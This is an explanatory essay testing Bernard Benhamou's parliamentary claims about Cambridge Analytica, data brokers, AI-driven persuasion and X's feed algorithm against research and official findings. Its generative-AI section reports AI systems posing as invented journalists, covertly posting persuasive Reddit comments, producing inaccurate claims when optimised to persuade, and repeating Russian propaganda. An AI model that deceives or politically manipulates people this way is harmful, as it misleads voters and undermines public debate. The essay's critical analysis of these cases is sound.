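# Bernard Benhamou on generative AI, disinformation and threats to democracy

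## Who Benhamou is and what he took from Cambridge Analytica

Bernard Benhamou is a French internet policy specialist, a former government official and the secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique (Institute for Digital Sovereignty), an association he helped create in 2015. In hearings before the French parliament, he argues that personal data, artificial intelligence and social media algorithms together allow foreign states and platform owners to manipulate elections and public debate. Between 2019 and 2025 he repeatedly cited Cambridge Analytica as an example, a British political consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users and shut down in 2018. Regulators and legislators on both sides of the Atlantic investigated the affair at length, and their findings support part of his account and contradict another part.

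Benhamou came to the subject through diplomacy. From 2003 to 2006 he assisted the French ambassador in United Nations negotiations on internet governance, which covers who sets the network's rules and manages shared resources such as domain names. He later served the French government as interministerial delegate for internet uses. At a hearing on 2 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2026), he quoted an article that he and a colleague had published in the journal *Politique étrangère* in 2006. He said it contains the first known use of the term "souveraineté numérique". Digital sovereignty means the ability of a state, or of Europe, to decide on its own digital technologies and enforce its law on them. Pierre Bellanger, head of the radio station Skyrock, also told a Senate inquiry in 2019 that he had developed the concept. The testimony of both men appears in Longuet (2019),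 *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique*.

In Souveraine Tech's April 2022 interview *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés*, Benhamou described himself as an activist in this field, not a witness. In his hearings he often cites "studies" without naming them, so anyone who wants to check his claims has to work out which ones he means.

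### The argument as a chain

On 5 February 2025 Benhamou spoke to the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly about foreign interference in elections. His remarks, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2025), amount to an account of five steps. Companies collect personal data. They infer people's traits from the data (psychological profiling), for instance using a list of Facebook likes to estimate how sociable or anxious someone is. A campaign then sends different political messages to small groups or individuals according to what it knows of them (microtargeting). A platform's algorithm may show a message to far more people than would otherwise see it (amplification). The last step is a political effect, such as a changed vote or a more polarised public.

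Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, applies to the third link. Large language models, the text systems behind chatbots, can write the messages without human staff.

Some links are easier to verify than others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A company can hold a lot of data and still profile people badly, or profile them well and send them advertisements that change nobody's mind.

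The chain can also work with true messages, so it covers more than disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. It doesn't require a foreign state either. Foreign digital interference is a narrower term for covert online campaigns by or for a foreign actor to distort another country's public debate. Claire Benoit of Viginum, the French state service that detects such campaigns, described their usual forms at the same hearing. She said operators impersonate official bodies and news media, run networks of fake accounts, fill them with AI-made content and exploit influencers. She did not list psychological profiles, but the historian David Colon, the third speaker, mentioned advertising tools that single out individuals.

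### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica began in 2013 as an offshoot of a British consultancy, Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL). It worked for Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination and then for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. Through his company, Global Science Research, Kogan ran a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife", which offered users a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let an app collect data on users' friends without the friends' consent. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* puts the number of people whose data was exposed at 87 million, mostly in the United States, or roughly 320 for each person who installed the app.

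The quiz-takers' answers gave each of them a score on five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A statistical model was then trained to match these scores with the Facebook likes that tended to go with them, so it could estimate the traits of the quiz-takers' friends from their likes alone. Cambridge Analytica combined the results with other data on American voters.

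The last step was the advertisement. Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, explained it in a 2016 talk using the example of gun rights. An anxious and conscientious voter would see an ad showing a burglar breaking a window, while a voter attached to tradition would see one showing a father and son out hunting.

Elizabeth Denham, head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gave parliament her final account of the Cambridge Analytica affair in a letter in October 2020. Her investigators had examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. The ICO (2020) confirmed that the company had bought commercial data in bulk, over 130 billion data points by one estimate, and merged it with the data Kogan had supplied. Copies of the Facebook data were on various servers and private Gmail accounts, with little thought for security.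 The company's technology was less remarkable than its reputation suggested, as most of its models came from off-the-shelf analytical tools. Some of its own staff worried about what their leaders were telling the public about the company's influence.

Several sanctions followed. The US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine against Facebook in July 2019, and the ICO fined it £500,000, the maximum British law then allowed. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an ICO order. Nix received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director in Britain. All these penalties were for the handling of data or the conduct of a business, and no authority found that anyone had changed the result of an election.

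The ICO was more definite about the 2016 British referendum. It found no involvement by Cambridge Analytica beyond some early enquiries about data held by the UK Independence Party. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica wasn't involved in Brexit campaign, ICO says*, the harvested data could not have served the Leave campaign anyway, because it covered American voters. Byline Times, in *Outside the system* (2020), objected that newspapers and pro-Brexit politicians were treating the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as a general acquittal. The objection is fair, because the letter confirms serious misuse of data and Denham repeated in it that she saw "systemic vulnerabilities" in democratic systems. But the letter does not supply the missing evidence of an effect on voters.

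### What Benhamou made of it

Benhamou told Souveraine Tech that two scandals brought digital sovereignty into public view. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, revealed how the agency drew on the data of American internet companies, which showed what a foreign state could learn about Europeans. The Cambridge Analytica scandal later showed a private firm using the same kind of data for political ends. At a June 2019 conference of the French, German and Polish upper houses, where Benhamou moderated the debates, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly also said these two events had woken people up (Sénat, 2019).

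In the 2022 interview he extended the argument to the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. He said that the conspiracy movement QAnon would not have existed without Facebook's microtargeting algorithms, and that its followers met only because of Facebook's recommendations. This conflates microtargeting, in which an advertiser picks an audience, with recommendation, in which the platform suggests groups and posts to its users. QAnon also began on the anonymous message board 4chan in 2017, not on Facebook. Facebook helped it grow, which is a serious charge, but the Cambridge Analytica affair is not evidence for it.

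His claims about the affair itself have grown bolder over the years. In May 2019, under oath before the Senate inquiry, he called it one of the worst excesses of American laissez-faire. He added that Trump had won by a few tens of thousands of people, and that platforms were quite capable of exerting an influence of that size. The transcript in Longuet gives the margin as 0.09 per cent of the "grands électeurs", which must be a slip, since the electoral college has only 538 members. His point still holds, because about 78,000 votes in three states decided the election, out of some 137 million. But this argument concerned only what platforms could do.

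In a December 2019 interview with Annales des Mines, Benhamou described the scandals as a strange opportunity for Europe to build technologies that respect privacy. He also called micro-profiling politically dangerous because it favours radical and populist movements.

In October 2020, Benhamou went from describing a capacity to asserting a fact. He told a parliamentary mission on digital sovereignty that the affair had let people see how a fringe of the electorate could swing under highly individualised mass manipulation (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2020). He said this less than four weeks after the date of Denham's letter, and nothing in her findings supports his claim. In February 2025, he added the Russian secret services to his account of the affair.

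### Do profiles know more than relatives?

At that hearing, Benhamou said that psychological profiles are now more detailed than what a person's relatives could know, and that studies had shown this for psychological, political and sexual traits. He didn't name the studies, but his description fits two papers from researchers who worked with Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre.

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel analysed the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time. For a gay and a heterosexual man, the figure was 88 per cent. The model was less accurate at predicting personality. The correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from about 0.3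 to 0.43 depending on the trait, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

The comparison with relatives comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). In the study, 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A model estimated their answers from their Facebook likes, and for many of the volunteers a Facebook friend filled in a short questionnaire about them. The model's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, and the friends' at 0.49. With ten likes the model did better than a work colleague, with 150 better than a family member, and with 300 better than a spouse.

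Benhamou is citing a real result, but it is narrower than he suggests. The study compared predictions of five personality scores, judged against each person's own questionnaire, on which the researchers had also trained the model. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the differences between people. Nobody tested whether the model knew more about a volunteer's illnesses, loyalties or past than a relative would. The conditions were also favourable, with willing participants and plenty of likes. Kogan, who used a similar method, later said that his scores were about six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than all five right. He had strong reasons to play down his work, but the doubts that the ICO found among Cambridge Analytica's staff support his account.

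Benhamou's case is strongest on political and sexual profiling. Likes that seem innocent reveal facts that people may have chosen not to disclose. Predictions that are right 88 per cent of the time are accurate enough to harm someone whom a government or an employer might persecute.

### Tens of thousands of parameters

Data brokers gather personal data from many sources and sell it. In 2019 Benhamou told the Senate that the law should eventually ban their trade because their business model makes them impossible to control. In 2025 he said that they can assemble tens of thousands of parameters on each individual, covering medical, philosophical, sexual and political life. He gave no source then, but at the Assemblée nationale in 2020 he had credited the figure to a *Financial Times* investigation and applied it only to certain brokers.

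Official figures are lower. The US Federal Trade Commission examined nine brokers in *Data Brokers* (2014) and found that one of them held 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer. Cambridge Analytica advertised up to 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, but the 130 billion points in the ICO's letter would give that many people an average of fewer than 600 each. The market has grown since then, and some catalogues may well list tens of thousands of attributes. A catalogue shows what a broker can record about somebody, but it doesn't show how many entries are filled in for a given person or how many are correct. Many are guesses, such as an interest in diabetes that the broker infers from purchases.

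The exact number of data points matters less to his argument than he implies. A few hundred are already an intrusion if they include health and political leanings, and more may add little persuasive power. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues used survey experiments to find out which advertisement on a policy issue worked best on which people. In one of their studies, targeting beat other ways of choosing the message by 70 per cent or more on average, though mainly on one of the two issues. They detected no further gain from targeting people by more than one characteristic.

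### The alleged Russian link

In February 2025, Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale that the Cambridge Analytica affair "has been documented as being linked to the Russian services", despite some attempts to deny it.

The bipartisan US Senate Intelligence Committee came to a different conclusion after investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to Senator Mark Warner's office, the committee spent more than three years on the inquiry, interviewed over 200 witnesses and reviewed more than a million pages. The fifth volume of its report also examines private companies that had offered their services in the election, including Cambridge Analytica. *A Collusion Reading Diary* (Carney, Fry and colleagues, 2020) summarises that volume for the legal website Lawfare. The committee found "no convincing evidence" that Russia's government or intelligence services had worked with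 or through any of these companies to interfere in the election. The quoted wording appears in a blog's copy of the summary, *Non-state meddling and conclusions; 'Lawfare' summary of Senate Intel. Concluding Report (Vol.V)* (2020).

In Britain, the ICO found no additional evidence on the company's servers of Russian involvement. It had passed on to the National Crime Agency reports of possible access to the data from Russia, because such matters were outside the ICO's remit.

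There were reasons to suspect a link. Kogan had a post at St Petersburg State University, SCL had presented its methods to the Russian oil company Lukoil, and Nix had approached WikiLeaks about Hillary Clinton's emails. The lack of evidence does not rule a link out, because several senior figures refused to speak to the ICO and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. But Benhamou said that the link was documented, not just possible, and on the public record that is wrong.

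He may have merged separate stories. Russia did interfere in 2016, in part through the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm that paid people to post under false identities. The Senate committee also found that Paul Manafort, who chaired Trump's campaign for a time, had passed campaign data to a Russian intelligence officer, as Axios reported in *Senate report finds Manafort passed campaign data to Russian intelligence officer* (2020). Neither of these documented cases depended on Cambridge Analytica.

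### Did it move votes?

It is unclear whether the profiles played a part in Trump's victory. Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim reported in *Data Firm Says 'Secret Sauce' Aided Trump; Many Scoff* (*The New York Times*, 2017) that Cambridge Analytica's executives conceded they had not used personality profiling for Trump. Cruz's campaign had tried the company's data and been disappointed. In an early test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters whom the company had marked as Cruz supporters preferred someone else. Cruder targeting did take place. In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a database from Trump's 2016 campaign, on which Cambridge Analytica staff had worked. It marked 3.5 million Black Americans for "deterrence", apparently in the hope that they would stay at home. Nobody has established how many did so because of it.

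The best evidence that personality targeting works concerns shopping. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook advertisements that reached 3.5 million people. They wrote versions for extraverts and introverts, or for people high and low in openness, and chose the audiences by their likes. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones. These percentages sound large because the base is tiny. In the experiment with a beauty retailer, over three million people saw an advertisement and 390 bought something.

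Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) also pointed out, in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, that Facebook's system selects which users within an audience see each advertisement, favouring those likely to respond. The groups that Matz and colleagues compared may therefore have differed in more than the advertisement they saw, and Facebook's selection of users may explain some of the gain.

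It is harder to change how people vote than to get them to buy make-up. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments from the United States. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on whom people vote for in a general election. Most of the experiments tested ordinary campaigning, such as letters and visits, so they do not rule out a larger effect from better-targeted messages, but they make it unlikely that a firm with off-the-shelf models and unreliable scores swung a large group of voters.

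Benhamou's strongest argument here rests on the small margin. When 78,000 votes decide an election, an effect too small for any of these studies to detect could in principle change the result. But the same reasoning applies to everything else that affected the campaign, from the weather to a candidate's travel plans, so it cannot show that Cambridge Analytica was the cause.

When Benhamou testified again in April 2026, he did not mention the Cambridge Analytica affair. He instead cited a study in *Nature* on large language models as proof that software can change political opinions.

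## Generative AI as a cheap tool of persuasion and foreign interference

At the April 2026 hearing, Benhamou also told the Assemblée nationale under oath that a robot costing 400 dollars a month can now replace a troll farm and send personalised messages to millions of people. He had said much the same there in February 2025, when he compared the robot with the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who financed the Internet Research Agency. Prigozhin's operations needed many employees and a lot of equipment. Now, Benhamou said, somebody writes a prompt telling the AI whom to target and which candidate to help or harm, and the AI does the rest. The recipient believes they are talking to a human being. His evidence was an experiment called CounterCloud.

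### What 400 dollars bought

An engineer using the pseudonym Nea Paw built CounterCloud with one other person in about two months in 2023. The system scanned news articles and tweets, selected which ones to answer, and used a language model to write articles and tweets against them under the names of invented journalists. It cost less than 400 dollars a month to run and produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day.

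The public never saw CounterCloud's output, because the articles stayed behind a password and the tweets were never sent. In *Hacking Reality*, a talk at a Canadian security conference, Banias (2023) said the experiment proved that mass AI-powered disinformation is possible, and confirmed that the tool would not be released. The engineer judged the output convincing 90 per cent of the time, but this was a personal impression, since there were no readers to ask. The experiment therefore measured what propaganda costs to produce, but not whether it works.

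It also falls well short of millions of personalised messages. At 50 tweets a day, the system would have needed about 55 years to write a million. Language models have become much cheaper since 2023, so writing a million short messages for 400 dollars may well be possible by now. Delivering them is harder, because the sender needs accounts that platforms do not delete and people who read the messages. CounterCloud also did not use psychological profiles, but chose whom to answer by the side they took.

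Other demonstrations support the point about cost. The Star's *The quick, cheap, easy process of building an AI-generated disinformation website* (2024) describes how Jack Brewster, a journalist at the anti-misinformation company NewsGuard, spent two days and a little over 100 dollars setting up a site that could publish dozens of false stories a day. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik went further and automated a whole campaign, including measuring its results, but he explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that it ran inside a simulated social platform.

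According to the American indictment of February 2018, the Internet Research Agency was part of a wider project that employed hundreds of people and was spending more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016, partly on audiences inside Russia. Much of the work consisted of building up accounts with large followings over several years, buying advertisements and persuading real Americans to hold rallies. AI can replace the writers at a tiny fraction of the cost, but Benhamou's claim that it does "the same work" leaves out these other tasks.

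A real operation shows the saving better than CounterCloud does. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-written articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The operators therefore produced more propaganda without losing quality, which is a narrower version of Benhamou's claim.

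### The study in *Nature*

In April 2026 Benhamou said that a recent study in *Nature* had found that large language models were four times as effective as a traditional political campaign at changing opinions. He didn't give a title, but the figure matches *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in December 2025.

Researchers ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans, asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to be polite and factual. The conversations took place about two months before the vote and lasted three rounds of messages.

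Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron also reports that chatbots shifted opponents by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the study.

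The "four times" figure is the ratio of the 3.9 points to the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* specifies that these were video ads. Nobody compared the chatbot with a whole campaign, which consists of months of advertising, visits, debates and news coverage. The multiple also depends on the chatbot. If 3.9 points is four times the effect of an advertisement, an advertisement is worth about one point, and the pro-Trump chatbot was only one and a half times as effective. The Canadian and Polish results would give a much higher multiple, but the benchmark comes from American elections.

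A shift on this scale does not necessarily change a vote either. A Trump voter whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The shift matters for people near the middle, and in a close election there may be enough of them to change the result.

Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, they can be confident that the conversations caused the shifts. But they can't tell how many voters would have such a conversation outside a study, and Rand himself calls getting people to engage with a bot "a high bar to clear". The participants had agreed to take part, knew they were talking to an AI and heard from only one side.

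Benhamou's scenario also differs in that his targets think they are writing to a person, but this may not matter much. Waldron reports a related experiment in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In an uncontrolled test over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than a thousand comments on a Reddit forum without telling its members. Their draft paper reported that these comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, but they dropped it after a public outcry over the deception. Members of that forum are an unusually willing audience, though, because they post their opinions so that others will try to change them.

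### Facts work better than profiles

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published in *Science* at the same time, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

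Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most successful of eight strategies, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

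Across all conversations, 81 per cent of the claims were rated accurate, but in the most persuasive settings nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. Propagandists benefit from the volume of claims, and the false ones seem to be a by-product rather than a source of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more convincing.

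Benhamou ties the danger of AI to personal data, so it matters whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the conversation, including training a model on participants' age, gender, party and ideology. Together they added an average of 0.43 points, compared with an average total effect of 9.4, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored by a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

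*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, offers some evidence that personal data does help. It involved debates among 900 Americans. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds of that person moving towards its position were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. But the study was far smaller than the one in *Science*, and the 81 per cent figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it does not isolate what personalisation adds. None of these studies used the detailed profiles that Benhamou attributes to data brokers. On present evidence, an operator with no personal data would be only slightly less persuasive.

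There is better evidence for his claim that manipulation has become available to almost anyone. In the *Science* study, extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that one-way messages written by openly available models can shift attitudes, even on polarised issues such as a ban on assault weapons. One-way messages are closer than conversations to what a bot would post to millions of people, but they are less persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text.

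AI can replace skilled human persuaders as well as clumsy ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for bonuses of up to 1,000 pounds. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further, and a troll farm's employees would presumably do worse than the debaters. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, so the advantage came from the amount of information it could produce.

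Interference campaigns try to prompt action as well as change opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operation could therefore gain more by mobilising sympathisers than by converting opponents. However, signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and these participants too were paid to talk to the AI.

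### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

In February 2025, Jérôme Buisson, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement national, objected to Benhamou that if more countries can interfere in an election and they want different results, their efforts might neutralise one another. Benhamou replied that all these campaigns push in the same direction, towards discrediting democracy. For example, he said, the Internet Research Agency had targeted both Black Americans and evangelical Christians to increase the vote for Trump and discourage the Democratic vote.

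He describes the agency's targeting correctly. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2019 that the agency had targeted Black Americans more than any other group. But the agency was one organisation with one preferred candidate, so its campaign can't show what happens when several states compete. The 2020 election is a better test. The US National Intelligence Council concluded in 2021 that Russia had worked against Joe Biden and Iran against Trump, but that both had tried to undermine confidence in the election, which is the effect Benhamou has in mind.

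Such campaigns do not necessarily work. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans before and after the 2016 election and checked which posts from the Internet Research Agency had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of it reached committed Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 American Twitter users in late 2017 and found no substantial effect of interacting with the agency's accounts.

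Both studies cover Twitter but not Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also very active, and neither could detect an effect so small that it would matter only in a very close race. They are still evidence against treating the agency as a success that AI now makes cheap to repeat. If hundreds of employees had no measurable influence on these users, automating their jobs does not by itself create influence.

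### People who stop believing true things

In the same reply, Benhamou said that the danger is more that people no longer believe true things than that they believe false ones. He said that deepfakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video that show people doing or saying what they did not, "mithridatise" us against the truth. The verb comes from King Mithridates, who is said to have taken small doses of poison until it no longer harmed him. Benhamou means that people who see enough fakes become immune to real evidence.

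Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) tested part of this idea in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*. They showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More people were uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. Benhamou would expect this, but the study measured reactions to a single video, and some distrust of news on social media is sensible.

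Politicians can exploit the doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno gave more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called the reports misinformation regained some support when the evidence was text, but not when it was video, which suggests that people still trusted video. The researchers ran these surveys between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, and voters may since have become more willing to believe such claims about video.

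David Colon, the historian at the February 2025 hearing, used the same image of immunity in a hopeful sense, saying that a society exposed to a flood of interference can develop it collectively. French media used to sensationalize each Russian campaign, but they reacted less after Viginum exposed several in a row. Colon wants France to become more like Finland, where he says daily interference has very little impact on public debate.

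The two men disagree about whether people can learn to reject falsehoods without rejecting true information too. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) studied this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks and media literacy advice made them less likely to believe false claims, but also more sceptical of true ones. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it politically biased. Suspicion of a chatbot is useful when it spreads propaganda, but here it helped preserve mistaken beliefs. Colon's proposal to teach the public about manipulation techniques therefore risks making people doubt true information too, and Benhamou's worry is a good reason to measure that effect.

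### Content is cheap, but audiences are not

Claire Benoit of Viginum responded most directly to the claim about 400 dollars. She said that AI greatly increases the capacity to generate content but does not yet multiply the channels for distributing it, and that distribution is the key to amplification. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the main bottleneck for AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all.

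Later operations mostly support Benoit's view. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a secret Russian-funded network that paid people about 170 dollars a month to post propaganda on TikTok and Facebook. The organisers told participants to write the posts with ChatGPT, but they would have had no reason to pay people if a robot could do the whole job for 400 dollars. The governing pro-European party kept its majority. Viginum's May 2025 report analysed 77 campaigns by Storm-1516, a Russian operation that uses deepfakes among other methods. The operators relied on throwaway accounts and paid influencers to spread the campaigns.

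Benoit's "not yet" may soon be out of date, however. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations with members of the public, which would make the language model itself a channel. A Lawfare podcast discusses documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe something close to Benhamou's robot. Its system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates false personas, and the documents describe operations aimed at Hong Kong and at Taiwan's 2024 election. The documents are evidence that someone has tried to build such a system, but it is unknown whether it persuaded anyone.

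Ordinary chatbots might also pass propaganda on to their users. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that Viginum exposed in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, publishes millions of articles that few people read. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the stories a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate, about 5 per cent, mainly on obscure subjects where the chatbots had few other sources. So far this is a small exception to Benoit's rule.

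## Amplification and the political role of Elon Musk's X

Benhamou agrees with Benoit that distribution matters most. In February 2025 he told the Assemblée nationale that the real problem was now amplification, not just who is responsible for content. On a platform such as TikTok, he said, a message can reach tens of millions of people, sometimes without its author's knowledge. Outsiders can't tell why, because the companies keep their recommendation algorithms secret. He advised the deputies to read *The Black Box Society*, in which the American law professor Frank Pasquale argues for opening such systems to democratic scrutiny.

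Nicolas Hénin and Robin Berjon made a similar argument about the French state in *Le Monde* in May 2026. Berjon's firm, Supramundane Agency, summarises the article in *La souveraineté numérique se construit par étapes* (2026). Hénin and Berjon described French Response, the foreign ministry's satirical account on X, as a tactical answer to a strategic problem, because it deals with content and not with channels. They argued that posting on X lends legitimacy to a platform that amplifies the lies the ministry is trying to rebut.

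### Does hostility pay?

Benhamou attributes amplification to social networks' commercial incentives. The networks depend on advertising, so they want people to stay, click, comment and share, which the industry calls engagement. Their algorithms predict which posts each user will react to and show those first. Benhamou said that the more politically radical a video is, the more views and shares it gets, and that platforms have therefore made radicalisation and polarisation part of their business model. He cited "sociological studies" for this without naming any.

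There is good evidence that hostility attracts engagement. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news media and politicians, and found that each word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds of a share by 67 per cent. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment showing that toxic content increases engagement.

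But hostile posts are not necessarily radical. In 2022 Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, published a study of how its algorithm treated politicians in seven countries, including France. They found no evidence that it amplified the far left and far right more than moderates. Research on YouTube, the platform that best fits Benhamou's claim about videos, has found little evidence that recommendations trap people in ever more one-sided content.

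The commercial explanation does not fit X well. In July 2023 Musk said that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half, after many companies stopped buying ads because they did not want to appear beside offensive posts. An owner who cared only about advertising would have changed course. If X favours radical content, Musk's politics may explain it better than his business model does.

Stray and colleagues tested whether a platform could rank posts differently without losing its audience. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the normal ranking, while the others got one of five alternatives, such as moving insults down or adding news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by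 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but on X it rose by about 20 seconds a day.

The effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Still, a less divisive feed did not drive people away, at least on X. This counts against Benhamou's warning that the problem will recur indefinitely unless Europe develops services with other business models.

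### Switching the algorithm on and off

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts they follow. The users became less engaged, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This seemed to show that feed algorithms have little political influence.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a reason to doubt that conclusion. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment. Switching them to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political opinions, as in the Meta study.

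Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, however, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. The algorithm showed them more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news media. Some began to follow conservative activists and kept seeing their posts even without the algorithm, which would explain why switching it off changed so little.

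The experiment is the best evidence for Benhamou's view that amplification can affect politics. It is weaker evidence for polarisation, because neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties or which one they identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks while political identity takes much longer. The seven-week experiment may therefore have been too short to detect such a change.

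Engagement rose among those who switched to the algorithm, as the commercial explanation predicts, but the algorithm may not always increase engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed by treating people as followers of the accounts they had retweeted the month before. In about a third of months, the simulated feed produced more engagement than the algorithmic one.

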